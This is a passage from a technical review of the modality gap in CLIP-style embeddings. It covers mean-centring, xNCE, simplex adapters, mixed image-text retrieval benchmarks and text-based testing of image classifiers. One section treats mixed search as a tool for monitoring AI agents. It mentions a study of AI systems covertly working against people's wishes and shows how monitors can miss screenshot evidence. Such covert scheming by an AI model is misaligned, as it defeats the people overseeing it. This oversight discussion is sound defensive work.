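The map reduced the distance between means on MS COCO and on two sets of synthetic animal scenes. On CLEVR, which contains simple coloured shapes, the distance grew slightly, but a map trained on CLEVR raised accuracy at choosing the correct caption over the swapped one from 0.58 to 0.95. Matching can therefore improve a great deal even when the gap does not shrink. Because the map acts only on text, an archive can keep its stored image embeddings.

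### Deleting the most separating entries

A few embedding entries have very different means for images and texts. Schrodi and colleagues ranked the entries by this difference, set them to zero one after another and rescaled the embeddings. The gap gradually closed, but performance dropped sharply and recovered only partly.

They illustrate the problem with an image embedding of (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3). The embedding of its correct caption is (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02), and the embedding of a wrong caption is (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45).

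| Entries set to zero | Cosine with the right caption | Cosine with the wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| First | 0.822 | 0.917 |
| First and second | 0.993 | 0.986 |

The first entry dominates all three vectors. After it is deleted, rescaling magnifies the small entries, and the wrong caption ranks first until the second entry is deleted too. Mean-centring subtracts only an entry's average value and keeps its variation, while deletion removes both.

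### Reference data and monitored data

Mean-centring and shifting both use averages computed from reference data, so the choice of data affects the result. Liang and colleagues used 5,000 image-caption pairs from MS COCO, enough to keep sampling error small. If the average cosines they measured in the encoders' final layers also hold in the shared space, the error in the estimated gap vector would typically be about 0.014 with 5,000 pairs and about 0.1 with 100.

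A mismatch between the reference data and the monitored data can do more damage. If $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the gap vector of the reference set and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ that of the monitored data, subtracting the reference means leaves a gap of

$$\|\Delta_{\text{new}}-\Delta_{\text{ref}}\|$$

before rescaling. CLIP's gap is 0.82 on MS COCO and 0.86 on ImageNet, which looks like a minor difference. But if the two gap vectors had a cosine of 0.9, centring ImageNet embeddings with MS COCO means would still leave a gap of 0.38. Similar lengths are therefore not enough to show that a correction will transfer.

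The gap can also be larger or smaller on new data. Schrodi and colleagues tested models trained on versions of the smallest CommonPool dataset. The model trained on the unfiltered version had a gap of 0.73 on MS COCO and 0.81 on ImageNet, and a model trained on a filtered version had gaps of 0.35 and 0.30.

Calculating the means from the monitored data avoids this mismatch, but those means also reflect what the items are about. Suppose the description "a dog" scores 0.28 with photographs of dogs and 0.18 with everything else. If 5% of the reference images show dogs, its average score is 0.185, and centring the images lowers a dog photograph's score to 0.095. If half show dogs, the average is 0.23 and the same photograph scores 0.05.

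A monitor that keeps updating its image and text means from recent traffic could therefore become less sensitive to content that is now common. A similar problem arises when the images and texts cover different topics, such as photographs of receipts and messages containing threats. The difference between their means then includes the difference in topic. A fixed reference set that covers the same topics in both modalities reduces both problems, but the operator would need to recheck any score threshold after changing the means.

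### Additional loss terms

Training can discourage the gap directly. Fahim and colleagues added terms to CLIP's loss that pull matched pairs together and spread the embeddings over the sphere:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i-y_i\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}(x)=\log\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-2\|x_i-x_j\|^2}$$

The spreading term is computed separately for images and texts, and the loss uses the average of the two. This adds comparisons between images and between texts, which CLIP's own loss lacks. An optional third term spreads mismatched images and captions apart.

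They fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO for nine epochs, with new final layers that produced 128-dimensional embeddings. Ordinary fine-tuning left a gap of 0.66. The alignment and within-modality terms reduced it to 0.08, and all three reduced it to 0.14. With the first two terms, the share of images for which the right caption ranked first fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.48 on Caltech-101 and from 0.13 to 0.14 on ImageNet.

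These gains are hard to apply to CLIP as people use it. The original model scored 0.56 on ImageNet in tests by Koishigarina and colleagues, so replacing its final layers and fine-tuning on a small dataset had removed most of its accuracy. The smaller gap also failed to transfer to five image-classification datasets, where the average gap was 0.53 with two added terms and 0.59 with three, compared with 0.71 for ordinary fine-tuning.

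Grassucci and colleagues use the same alignment term but spread out the midpoint of each matched pair, $(x_i+y_i)/2$, instead of each modality separately. Moving a midpoint moves both members of the pair together, which avoids pulling them apart. The spreading term is necessary because the alignment term alone could collapse the whole space into a small region. This training improved clustering on MS COCO and MSR-VTT, and it requires no change to the encoders' design.

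### Mixing negatives with xNCE

Mager and colleagues change which items the loss compares and call the result xNCE. In each batch, the algorithm swaps the image and text embeddings in a fixed share of the matched pairs, so that each takes the other's place in the two lists being compared. It then computes all the similarities between the lists, divides them by the temperature and applies CLIP's usual loss in both directions. The matched pairs stay on the diagonal of the similarity table, so the correct answers do not change.

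If the algorithm swaps only the beach dog pair and leaves the park dog and bus pairs alone, the model must match the beach caption to its photograph in a list that otherwise contains the park and bus captions. It must also match the park photograph to its caption in a list that includes the beach photograph. If the algorithm swaps a share r of the pairs, about 2r(1 - r) of the wrong candidates have the same modality as the item being matched. That is about 2% for r = 0.01 and half for r = 0.5.

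With these comparisons, a gap greatly increases the loss. In the constant-offset model with a gap of 0.82, an item of the same modality scores 0.34 higher than an equally relevant item of the other modality. At a temperature of 0.02, this advantage multiplies the wrong item's weight in the loss by about 20 million, which may explain why swapping even 1% of the pairs has a large effect.

Mager and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on MS COCO to compare xNCE with the alternatives. In the table, recall is the percentage of queries for which the right item ranked first, and separability is a linear classifier's accuracy at telling images from texts.

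| Training loss | Gap | Separability | Caption recall | Image recall | ImageNet zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, learned temperature | 0.88 | 100.0 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 51.9 |
| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 15.5 |
| InfoNCE with Fahim and colleagues' terms | 0.12 | 80.4 | 76.3 | 74.8 | 43.6 |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 54.0 |
| xNCE, 5% swapped | 0.08 | 61.0 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 50.7 |
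| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 46.3 |

With 1% of pairs swapped, xNCE closed most of the gap without affecting recall. Zero-shot accuracy rose by 0.7 points on Caltech-101, 2.9 on CIFAR-10, 4.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet. Swapping more pairs narrowed the gap further but lowered ImageNet accuracy. Fahim and colleagues' terms closed the gap as much as the 1% version but reduced ImageNet accuracy by 8.3 points, unlike in their own experiment.

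The baseline is a CLIP model fine-tuned on MS COCO, so the results do not show that xNCE improves on the released model. The xNCE runs also started at a temperature of 0.02 and the baseline at 0.01, which could account for some of the difference. In the experiment with two encoders for handwritten digits, xNCE cut the gap from 0.75 to 0.09 at a temperature of 0.01, but a probe's digit-recognition accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.1%.

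xNCE takes about as long to train as InfoNCE, while Fahim and colleagues' terms add 25% to 30%. All of these methods change the encoders, so an archive would need new embeddings for every item. Mager and colleagues have yet to train a model with xNCE from scratch.

### Simplex adapters

Gupta and colleagues freeze the encoders and train a small adapter that both modalities share. The adapter turns each embedding into a list of scores, and a softmax converts the scores into non-negative numbers that sum to one. Such lists form a shape called a simplex. For two lists p and q, the similarity is

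$$s(p,q)=-\frac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

so (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have a similarity of -0.2. The adapter trains for 200,000 steps with InfoNCE, using this score in place of the cosine, and the trainable parameters make up less than 1% of the total.

The table shows results for a two-layer adapter on three audio-text datasets and two image-text datasets. The retrieval tests use text queries. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right items appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

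| Dataset | Distance between means, before and after | RelGap, before and after | Retrieval, frozen model | Retrieval, adapter without softmax | Retrieval, adapter with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotho | 0.640, 0.011 | 0.75, 0.34 | 0.259 | 0.358 | 0.361 |
| SoundDescs | 0.488, 0.010 | 0.52, 0.18 | 0.273 | 0.520 | 0.507 |
| AudioCaps | 0.363, 0.006 | 0.38, 0.18 | 0.596 | 0.587 | 0.597 |
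| MS COCO | 0.810, 0.012 | 1.00, 0.24 | 0.630 | 0.688 | 0.686 |
| Flickr30k | 0.731, 0.022 | 0.89, 0.32 | 0.801 | 0.828 | 0.824 |

The distance between means fell by 97% to 99% across the five datasets, but RelGap, which adjusts for the spread of the embeddings, fell by only 53% to 76%. The softmax was not the only cause of the reduction, since the same adapter without it reduced RelGap from 1.00 to 0.44 on MS COCO.

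Most of the improvement in retrieval came from training an adapter at all. With a linear adapter on MS COCO, adding the softmax lowered the retrieval score from 0.711 to 0.691 for text queries and from 0.644 to 0.593 for image queries. On AudioCaps, the score for retrieving text from audio was 0.507 with the frozen model and 0.451 with the two-layer adapter and softmax.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the fixed coordinates of the simplex. They argue that the modalities can remain apart on a sphere because it looks the same after any rotation. But rotating both modalities together does not change the distance between them, so this symmetry alone cannot explain a gap.

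These adapters can process stored embeddings without running the encoders again, but the search index must support the new similarity score. The experiments used FLAVA for images and CLAP for audio, so the size of the effect on CLIP is unknown.

### Shared weights, hyperbolic spaces and filtered data

Two encoders with separate weights can drift apart during training, and sharing weights limits this. Grassucci and colleagues cite work by Eslami and de Melo that uses one transformer and one final projection for both images and text, which requires retraining the model. Shared layers do not always close the gap. Gupta and colleagues tested an adapter that uses the same attention layers for both modalities but produces ordinary embeddings, and it only reduced the gap on MS COCO from 0.81 to 0.62.

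Hyperbolic models also require new training, but they change the embedding space. In hyperbolic space, room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, because a general term such as "dog" can lie near the centre with many specific photographs farther out. Ramasinghe and colleagues use such a space to accept the gap rather than close it.

Better training data can also reduce the gap, but the effect may be small for large datasets. Schrodi and colleagues compared CommonPool models trained with and without a filter based on LAION-2B, a large web dataset. On MS COCO, filtering more than halved the gap for the smallest dataset but reduced it only from 0.88 to 0.85 for the largest.

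### Whether to keep the gap

Liang and colleagues did not try to close the gap, because they saw no clear evidence that a space without one is better. A photograph usually contains much more than its caption mentions. If training forced every image embedding to equal its caption's embedding, two different photographs captioned "a dog on a beach" would become indistinguishable. Gupta and colleagues note that closing the gap indiscriminately can disturb the relationships within each modality. Mager and colleagues cite work in which preserving the gap helped models that learn a series of tasks.

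This argument is strong against forcing matched pairs to coincide but much weaker against subtracting a constant. Subtraction leaves every distance between two images unchanged, so it removes no detail about what a photograph contains. The constant only identifies the modality, which a monitoring system usually knows from the file type and can store separately. Rescaling afterwards does change distances, but an operator can keep the original embeddings.

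Grassucci and colleagues also reply that the gap harms tasks that group items by meaning. If images and texts lie on opposite sides of a class's centre, each at an offset δ, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|z-\mu\|^2\approx\mathbb{E}\|z_0-\mu\|^2+\|\delta\|^2$$

where z is an embedding, $z_0$ is the same embedding without the offset and μ is the centre of the class. A gap of 0.82 gives δ a length of 0.41 and adds about 0.17 to the average squared distance in every class.

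For a monitor built on an existing model, it is safer to keep the original embeddings and apply a correction only for tasks that need one, such as clustering or ranking images and texts together. Changing the training for this purpose alone is harder to justify. In the xNCE experiments, reducing the gap from 0.12 to 0.05 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 7.7 points and did not improve retrieval.

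## Searching collections that mix images and text

Ranking images and texts together is one task that requires correcting for the modality gap, and people face it when they search for evidence of what an AI system has done. AI agents produce far more output than anyone can read, so analysts use software to find the relevant parts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect Scout for this purpose, and its *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains how to use the tool. Some of the evidence consists of images. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for real incidents of AI systems covertly working against people's wishes, used public links to chatbot conversations and screenshots. Screenshots can also record agents that work outside a chatbot.

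A keyword search cannot find words inside a screenshot, and it can also miss relevant passages in plain text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a keyword scanner that missed clear refusals because they contained none of the obvious words. An embedding search can avoid both problems because it ranks every item by its similarity to the query. But a reviewer or an automated monitor usually reads only the first few results, and so would usually miss a relevant screenshot ranked 200th.

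### Scoring the first ten results

Researchers often measure this kind of search with NDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, which depends only on the first ten results:

$$\mathrm{NDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{IDCG@10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{\mathrm{rel}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $\mathrm{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the item in place $i$, and IDCG@10 is the value of the sum when the items are in the best possible order. If a query has one relevant item, the score is 1 when that item comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it comes lower. The reported figure is an average over queries, so 0.02 could mean that the right item came first for 2% of queries and missed the top ten for all the others.

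### The screenshot test

In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP's search on collections that mix text and images. They took text documents from NFCorpus (medicine) and SciFact (scientific claims) and replaced a random share of them with screenshots of the same text. All the queries were text. A search tool that treated text and screenshots alike would score the same whatever share was replaced.

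CLIP scored 0.22 when every document was text, 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, and 0.36 when all were screenshots. At 99%, only about 36 of the 3,633 documents in NFCorpus, or 52 of the 5,183 in SciFact, are still text. That is enough to fill the top ten results for every query, so these texts can keep relevant screenshots out even when they are irrelevant themselves.

CLIP probably did better on all-screenshot collections than on all-text ones because its training compares texts with images but never with other texts. Its text encoder also processes only about the first 76 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have lowered the score for long text documents.

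To check that low-ranked screenshots caused the dip, Li and colleagues gave every screenshot a score of zero, which moved it to the bottom of the list. The simulated performance closely matched CLIP's real performance, so in a mixed collection CLIP did about as badly as a tool that ranks screenshots last. Mean-centring flattened the curve and improved performance.

The same dip appeared with OpenCLIP and SigLIP, in collections where photographs replaced captions, and in tests with video and audio. It also appeared in a test with image queries, so images can also crowd out text.

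### Removing only the gap direction

Mean-centring changes the embeddings in several directions at once, so its success does not prove that the gap caused the failure. Sharma and Saxena ran a more controlled test. They put images and captions from MS COCO or Flickr30k in a shared index, searched it with both images and texts, and counted only the matching item from the other modality as relevant. They then removed one direction at a time from all the embeddings.

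| Change to the embeddings | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 |
| Random directions removed | 0.0002 |
| Direction of second-greatest variation removed | 0.0013 |
| Gap direction removed | 0.2160 |
| Mean-centring | 0.2417 |

The starting score is so low partly because the strict definition of relevance required a hit to outrank nearly everything in the query's own modality. The comparison between rows is still strong evidence that the gap direction causes the failure, because removing other directions barely changed the score.

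Modality still influenced the order of search results after Sharma and Saxena corrected for the gap. Removing the gap direction lowered a measure of modality skew, adjusted for the share of images in the index, from 0.9999 to 0.80, and mean-centring lowered it to 0.82. Mean-centring reduced recall in ordinary searches from one modality to the other by 1.4 points, compared with 7.1 points for removing the gap direction.

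### Documents with an image and text

Many documents contain both text and images, such as a report with a chart. CLIP has no encoder for the combination, so Li and colleagues represented each document by a weighted average of its two embeddings, $\alpha y+(1-\alpha)x$, where $y$ is the text embedding, $x$ the image embedding and $\alpha$ the weight of the text. With the original embeddings, the best results usually came from using the text alone or the image alone, even though the average should describe the document better than either part. After mean-centring, a mixture worked best.

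Li and colleagues argue that the gap puts the average in a region where embeddings represent meaning poorly. A constant offset explains this result less well than it explains the screenshot test. Every document here had both an image and text, so before rescaling the offset would add the same amount to every score and leave the order unchanged. Mean-centring also lowers the scores of documents that resemble almost any query, which could explain part of the improvement.

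### MixBench

Li and colleagues built MixBench, a more realistic benchmark with equal numbers of image-only, text-only and combined documents. It has four parts: Google WIT (Wikipedia pages), MS COCO, OVEN (questions about what a photograph shows) and VisualNews (news photographs). They use the name GR-CLIP ("gap-removed") for CLIP with mean-centring. The table gives NDCG@10 before and after centring. They did not centre the embeddings of VLM2Vec, an embedding model built on a generative vision-language model.

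| Model | Google WIT | MS COCO | OVEN | VisualNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.505 to 0.648 | 0.426 to 0.656 | 0.389 to 0.465 | 0.596 to 0.754 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.566 to 0.678 | 0.605 to 0.699 | 0.387 to 0.467 | 0.653 to 0.796 |
| SigLIP | 0.546 to 0.692 | 0.327 to 0.696 | 0.372 to 0.532 | 0.385 to 0.769 |
| VLM2Vec (Qwen) | 0.632 | 0.753 | 0.412 | 0.734 |

SigLIP improved most, from an average of 0.41 to 0.67. That put it ahead of VLM2Vec's 0.63, although VLM2Vec needs about 75 times as much computation. VLM2Vec did best on MS COCO, which was part of its training data.

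One VisualNews query describes a former police officer who puts his head in his hands after a not-guilty verdict. CLIP's first five results were all texts about other events, including a death sentence and a general's conviction for murder. After mean-centring, the right photograph came first. Centring also changes the scale of the scores, so a threshold chosen for the original scores would no longer work. For one Google WIT query, the top score fell from 0.54 to 0.34.

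The reference means came from about 10,000 queries, 10,000 texts and 10,000 images. Queries had their own mean because they are usually much shorter than documents. Most of this data came from the training portions of the same four datasets, so MixBench provides little evidence about archives that differ from the reference data.

Centring can also leave images and texts misaligned. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which two images lie at (1, -0.1) and (1, 0.1), and their texts lie at (-0.1, 1) and (0.1, 1). After centring, the images differ only in the second coordinate and the texts only in the first, so every image is at right angles to its own text. Swapping the images' two coordinates would align each pair perfectly. On MixBench, applying a fitted orthogonal map, such as this swap, before centring consistently gave better results than centring alone.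 Fitting the map requires matched image-text pairs, so an archive that has none would need pairs from elsewhere.

### Retrievers built on generative models

Many newer search models process images and text in a single network adapted from a generative vision-language model. *Chaos in the Text* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these and four CLIP-style models. A large generative model wrote a detailed description and a short summary of every chart or slide in two test collections, so each document could appear as an image, a description, or an image with a summary.

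Both kinds of model showed a dip like the one in the screenshot test, doing well when the documents were all images or all text but much worse when the collection contained both. Adding documents that combined an image with a summary did not cause a new dip and made the existing one shallower.

Sun and colleagues then added irrelevant Wikipedia texts or irrelevant images to an image-only collection. The images lowered NDCG@10 modestly, while the same number of texts lowered it sharply. Every query was text, so the experiment does not show that text is always more disruptive. The constant-offset model predicts the same asymmetry for text queries and the reverse for image queries.

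With UniME, a retriever built on a generative model, a closely competing but irrelevant text outscored the relevant document for 52.6% of queries when that document was an image and for 18.8% when it was text. For Jina-embeddings-v5-omni, the figures were 53.2% and 12.8%. With the original CLIP, irrelevant texts outscored the relevant image for nearly all queries.

The table gives averages over six benchmarks of charts, slides and other visual documents, with NDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

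| Model | Images only | Mixed | Mixed, after mean-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 40.9 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 36.0 |
| AltCLIP | 49.5 | 19.7 | 36.9 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 | 51.4 | 42.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 | not tested |

The mixed test merged all six collections into one, so part of the drop comes from having more candidates. The effect of mean-centring is easier to interpret because the scores with and without it come from the same mixed collection. Centring nearly quadrupled CLIP's score, but SigLIP2's remained low. Even after centring, the scores varied with the proportions of images and texts.

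Sun and colleagues conclude that the ranking errors come from a "modality preference" inside the model rather than from the geometric gap. The two causes are hard to separate in CLIP, since a constant offset would produce the same preference. The errors that remain after centring need another explanation, as do those of the generative retrievers, because these have no separate image and text encoders that training could push apart.

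The results for ordinary photographs were less uniform. CLIP's average fell from 69.3 on image-only collections to 38.0 on MixBench, but Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B's rose from 66.6 to 73.7. Sun and colleagues suggest that written descriptions are easier to match with a text query than photographs. If so, replacing some photographs with descriptions can help a model more than mixing modalities hurts it.

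### Training with a shared comparison

A model can learn to rank texts well and images well without learning to compare the two. Suppose training uses one InfoNCE loss for text candidates and another for image candidates. InfoNCE depends only on differences between scores, so raising every text score by the same amount changes neither loss, and the texts can outscore the images by any amount. For example, a relevant text might score 0.7 and an irrelevant one 0.5, while a relevant image scores 0.4 and an irrelevant one 0.2. At a temperature of 0.05, each loss is only 0.02, so training appears to have succeeded, but a shared ranking places the irrelevant text above the relevant image.

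Trident, the training method that Sun and colleagues propose, puts all the candidates in one comparison. Each query has three relevant versions of the same document: its text, its image, and the image with a summary. With $s_j$ for the score of candidate $j$, P for these three versions and N for the irrelevant candidates, the loss is

$$L=-\frac13\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{\exp(s_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\in P\cup N}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

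In the example, leaving out the combined version and averaging over the two relevant items gives a shared loss of 3.02. Raising both image scores by 0.3 lowers it to 0.71 but doesn't change the separate losses. Like xNCE, Trident makes images and texts compete directly, so a constant advantage for one modality raises the loss.

Sun and colleagues also split the loss into two parts and a constant:

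$$L=-\log\rho+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,r)+\log 3$$

The total probability of the three relevant versions is ρ, so the first part falls as they gain probability from irrelevant candidates. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal shares, u, and the versions' actual shares of that probability, r. It is zero when the actual shares are equal and grows when one version dominates. Without the second part, training could reduce the loss mainly by raising the score of the text version, which is often the easiest to match.

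On the six visual-document benchmarks, a Trident model trained from Qwen3-VL-2B scored 73.9 on the mixed collection, compared with 40.1 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B. Training Jina-CLIP-v2 with Trident raised its score from 42.7 to 55.5. Scores on image-only collections were also higher with Trident, by about 2.9 and 1.6 points respectively.

Most of the improvement came from the training data. Models trained on the three versions without the shared loss scored 66.4 and 55.1, so the loss added 7.5 points for the Qwen model and only 0.4 for Jina. The roughly 41,000 training examples were questions about visual documents, like those in the tests, which may also have helped. In a separate experiment with photographs, the Trident model based on Qwen averaged 76.8 on MixBench, only 3.1 points above Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, but did worse on OVEN.

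Sun and colleagues also tried an extra penalty that pushed the scores of the three versions closer together, but it slightly lowered the final retrieval score. An image can contain details that its description omits, so the best score for each version need not be the same.

### Searching each modality separately

A search tool can avoid comparing images with texts by keeping them in separate collections. *UniversalRAG* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a router, a model that decides which collections to search for each query. The alternatives that put everything in a single index were heavily biased towards text. One of them, VLM2Vec-V2, returned only text even when the query called for images or video.

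VLM2Vec-V2 retrieved from the right modality for 25% of queries, and its recall in the first five results was 4.1%. With a trained router to choose the collection, the figures were 95.3% and 44.8%. The routed system also used a different text encoder, which may explain part of the gain. On unfamiliar datasets, the router's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 71.3%, and a wrong choice can exclude the relevant collection from the search.

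For oversight, it is safer to search every collection each time and show the best results from each. When Yeo and colleagues gave a language model results from all the collections, its answers scored an average of 34.1, compared with 42.4 with routing, because some of the results were irrelevant. But a reviewer looking for rare evidence may accept extra reading to lower the risk of missing a screenshot. Converting screenshots to text would also put everything in one modality, but it takes additional processing and can lose visual information.

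### What a missing image shows

These experiments are all retrieval benchmarks, and none measured how often a reviewer or monitor missed misconduct because of the gap. The benchmark queries have known answers, but a reviewer may not know whether any evidence exists.

If no image appears among the top results of a mixed search, the reviewer learns only that other items scored higher. A relevant image may still exist, and the texts ranked above it may be less relevant. This can happen even when the retriever finds texts well. In a mixed collection tested in *MiMIC* (2026), a retriever called VISTA had a recall within the first 20 results of 82.9% for texts and 5.1% for images.

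Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that an archive contains a relevant screenshot. If the search had an 82.9% chance of finding it, an unsuccessful search would lower the reviewer's estimate to about 15%. With a 5.1% chance, the estimate would fall only to 49%, so the unsuccessful search would be almost no evidence that the archive doesn't contain one.

An unsuccessful search of the images alone is better evidence that the material is absent, because a constant offset between images and text no longer affects the order of results. The search is still limited by how well the model matches images with text. A reviewer can estimate this by adding screenshots of known documents to a copy of the archive and counting how many appear in the results that a person or monitor would read.

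## Explaining and testing image classifiers with text

Comparing text with images, as a search does, can also help a reviewer find out what an image classifier has learned. Zhang and colleagues used this comparison to test classifiers without collecting test images. They trained a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings and gave it the embeddings of sentences, such as descriptions of seabirds photographed in a forest. Retrieval-based explanations describe an image or a decision by the captions or concepts nearest to it in the embedding space. Both methods use a sentence's embedding in place of an image's, although the two lie in separate regions of the space.

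### When a classifier gives the same answer for text

Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on image embeddings, with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights, gives exactly the same output for each caption as for its image if three conditions hold. Every image embedding must equal its caption's embedding plus the same vector g, all image embeddings must have the same component along g, and they must average to zero in every direction perpendicular to g.

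The classifier multiplies an embedding by a matrix of weights, W. Its training targets, $\tilde e$, are the class labels minus the average label. Every image has the form $\Pi(x)+\tau g$, where $\Pi(x)$ is the part perpendicular to the gap and the number τ is the same for all images. The loss then splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\|Wx-\tilde e\|^2=\tau^2\|Wg\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|W\,\Pi(x)-\tilde e\|^2$$

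The gap appears only in the term $\tau^2\|Wg\|^2$. Removing W's component along g makes this term zero and also lowers the penalty, so training removes that component. An image and its caption then get the same output, because $Wx-Wy=Wg=0$.

CLIP only partly meets these conditions, because its offset varies from pair to pair and its image embeddings do not seem to average to zero outside the gap direction. A classifier with a free intercept would not need the second condition.

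### Accuracy on images and captions

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to detect 80 kinds of object in MS COCO, using either the images or their captions, and tested each classifier on both. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the 80 kinds, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of reported objects that are present with the share of present objects that the classifier reports.

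| Classifier | Same modality | Other modality | Other modality, after mean-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on images | 67.9 | 54.3 | 61.7 |
| Small neural network, trained on images | 71.6 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Linear, trained on captions | 66.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 |
| Small neural network, trained on captions | 68.3 | 59.3 | 61.7 |

Captions leave out some of the objects in a photograph, so a classifier trained on images would score lower on captions even if it transferred perfectly. The linear classifier trained on captions is a fairer baseline. It scored 66.3 on captions, and the one trained on images scored 12.0 points less. Mean-centring recovered 7.4 of those points. By this estimate, the difference between the mean image and caption embeddings caused more than half of the shortfall.

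The paper also reports that the linear classifier gave the same answer for an image and its caption 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% after centring. These figures are less impressive given that a classifier with random weights gave matching answers 86.4% of the time.

Detecting 80 objects requires 80 yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold, and thresholds are sensitive to a constant offset. Centring mattered less on ImageNet, where a classifier only has to pick the highest-scoring class. After training on images, a linear classifier correctly labelled 85.2% of class descriptions with the original embeddings and 87.5% with centred ones. It correctly labelled only 70.9% of images, presumably because a sentence containing the class name is easier to classify than a photograph.

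### Finding errors with written descriptions

To look for errors, Zhang and colleagues list attributes that might matter, such as species and background, and use templates to combine them into sentences. They run the classifier on the sentences for each combination and rank the combinations by performance. Because sentences are easy to generate, the test can cover combinations that are missing from the available photographs.

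They built three classifiers with known faults. The first, trained on Waterbirds, distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds of each kind appear against the matching background. The second, trained on FairFace, classifies gender, and its training faces matched the racial makeup of Montana, with 92.8% White faces and 0.3% Black faces. The third was trained only on orange triangles and green squares from dSpritesV, a dataset of simple coloured shapes.

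| Group | Accuracy predicted from text (%) | Accuracy on images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 33 | 32 |
| Landbirds on water | 70 | 65 |
| Black faces | 91 | 90 |
| White faces | 94 | 96 |
| Green triangles | 16 | 6 |
| Orange squares | 30 | 3 |
| Pink triangles | 50 | 99 |
| Red triangles | 57 | 100 |

The sentences identified the right groups on Waterbirds and FairFace, and the two worst groups on dSpritesV. The paper also counts pink triangles as a correct discovery because the training data contained none, but the classifier got 99% of the real images right, so pink and red triangles were false alarms. A reviewer should check a group found this way with a few real images before relying on it.

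A constant offset could distort these predictions by pushing all descriptions towards the same class. Predicted performance would then be too low for one kind of bird on both backgrounds and too high for the other. The Waterbirds figures show no such pattern, since the results for text and images differed by at most about five points in each of the four combinations of bird and background.

The wording of the sentences had a larger effect. With one plain sentence per group, the rank correlation between accuracy on text and accuracy on FairFace images was only 0.08. Using more fluent sentences, several templates, and probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers raised it to 0.56, compared with 0.43 from generating 20 artificial images per group.

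Zhang and colleagues measure how much an attribute influences a prediction by averaging the change in predicted probability from adding it to each possible combination of the other attributes. "Ocean" raised the probability of "waterbird" by 0.31, and "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19. On dSpritesV, "orange" raised the probability of "triangle" by 0.37, although colour should not matter.

Text can also repair some errors. Further training on sentences about the weak groups raised accuracy from 32% to 56% for photographs of waterbirds on land and from 65% to 83% for landbirds on water. The paper concludes that this beats JTT, a training method that gives more weight to examples the model got wrong, but JTT did better on waterbirds on land, at 59%. Another method, GDRO, reached 74% for that group, but it requires attribute labels for the training images.

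### Similar descriptions and influential ones

Classifiers that do not use CLIP's embeddings need a translation step before their features can be compared with text. Text-To-Concept (Moayeri et al., 2023) fits a linear map with a constant term from a classifier's features to CLIP's image embeddings. A reviewer can then rank written descriptions by their cosine similarity to the mapped features. The fit uses only images, so the mapped features lie in CLIP's image region and the gap between them and the text embeddings remains. However, a constant offset between the two does not change the ranking, because all the candidates are texts.

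The nearest description may fit the image without giving the reason for the classifier's decision. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, with seeds on the ground. Two similarity-based methods returned "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", which apply to many birds. The paper's own method, FaithTrace, returned "orange mottled plumage".

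FaithTrace ranks descriptions by their effect on the predicted class. Let z be the classifier's features for an image, h(z) the mapped features, t the text embedding of a description and $g_c$ the score of class c. The method computes

$$v_t=\nabla_z\cos\big(h(z),t\big),\qquad \text{influence}=\nabla_z\,g_c(z)\cdot\frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}$$

The vector $v_t$ is the direction in which a small change to the features most increases their similarity to the description. The influence is the rate at which the class score rises along that direction. If the influence is negative, moving the features slightly in that direction lowers the score of the class the description was meant to explain.

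The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five classifiers, with 130 candidate descriptions per prediction. Text-To-Concept's top description had negative influence for 35% to 49% of the photographs, depending on the classifier, compared with 0.7% to 4.2% for FaithTrace's. The Text-To-Concept result is good evidence that similarity is a poor guide to what drives a prediction. FaithTrace's result is much weaker evidence because the method selects descriptions by influence, which is also what the test measures.

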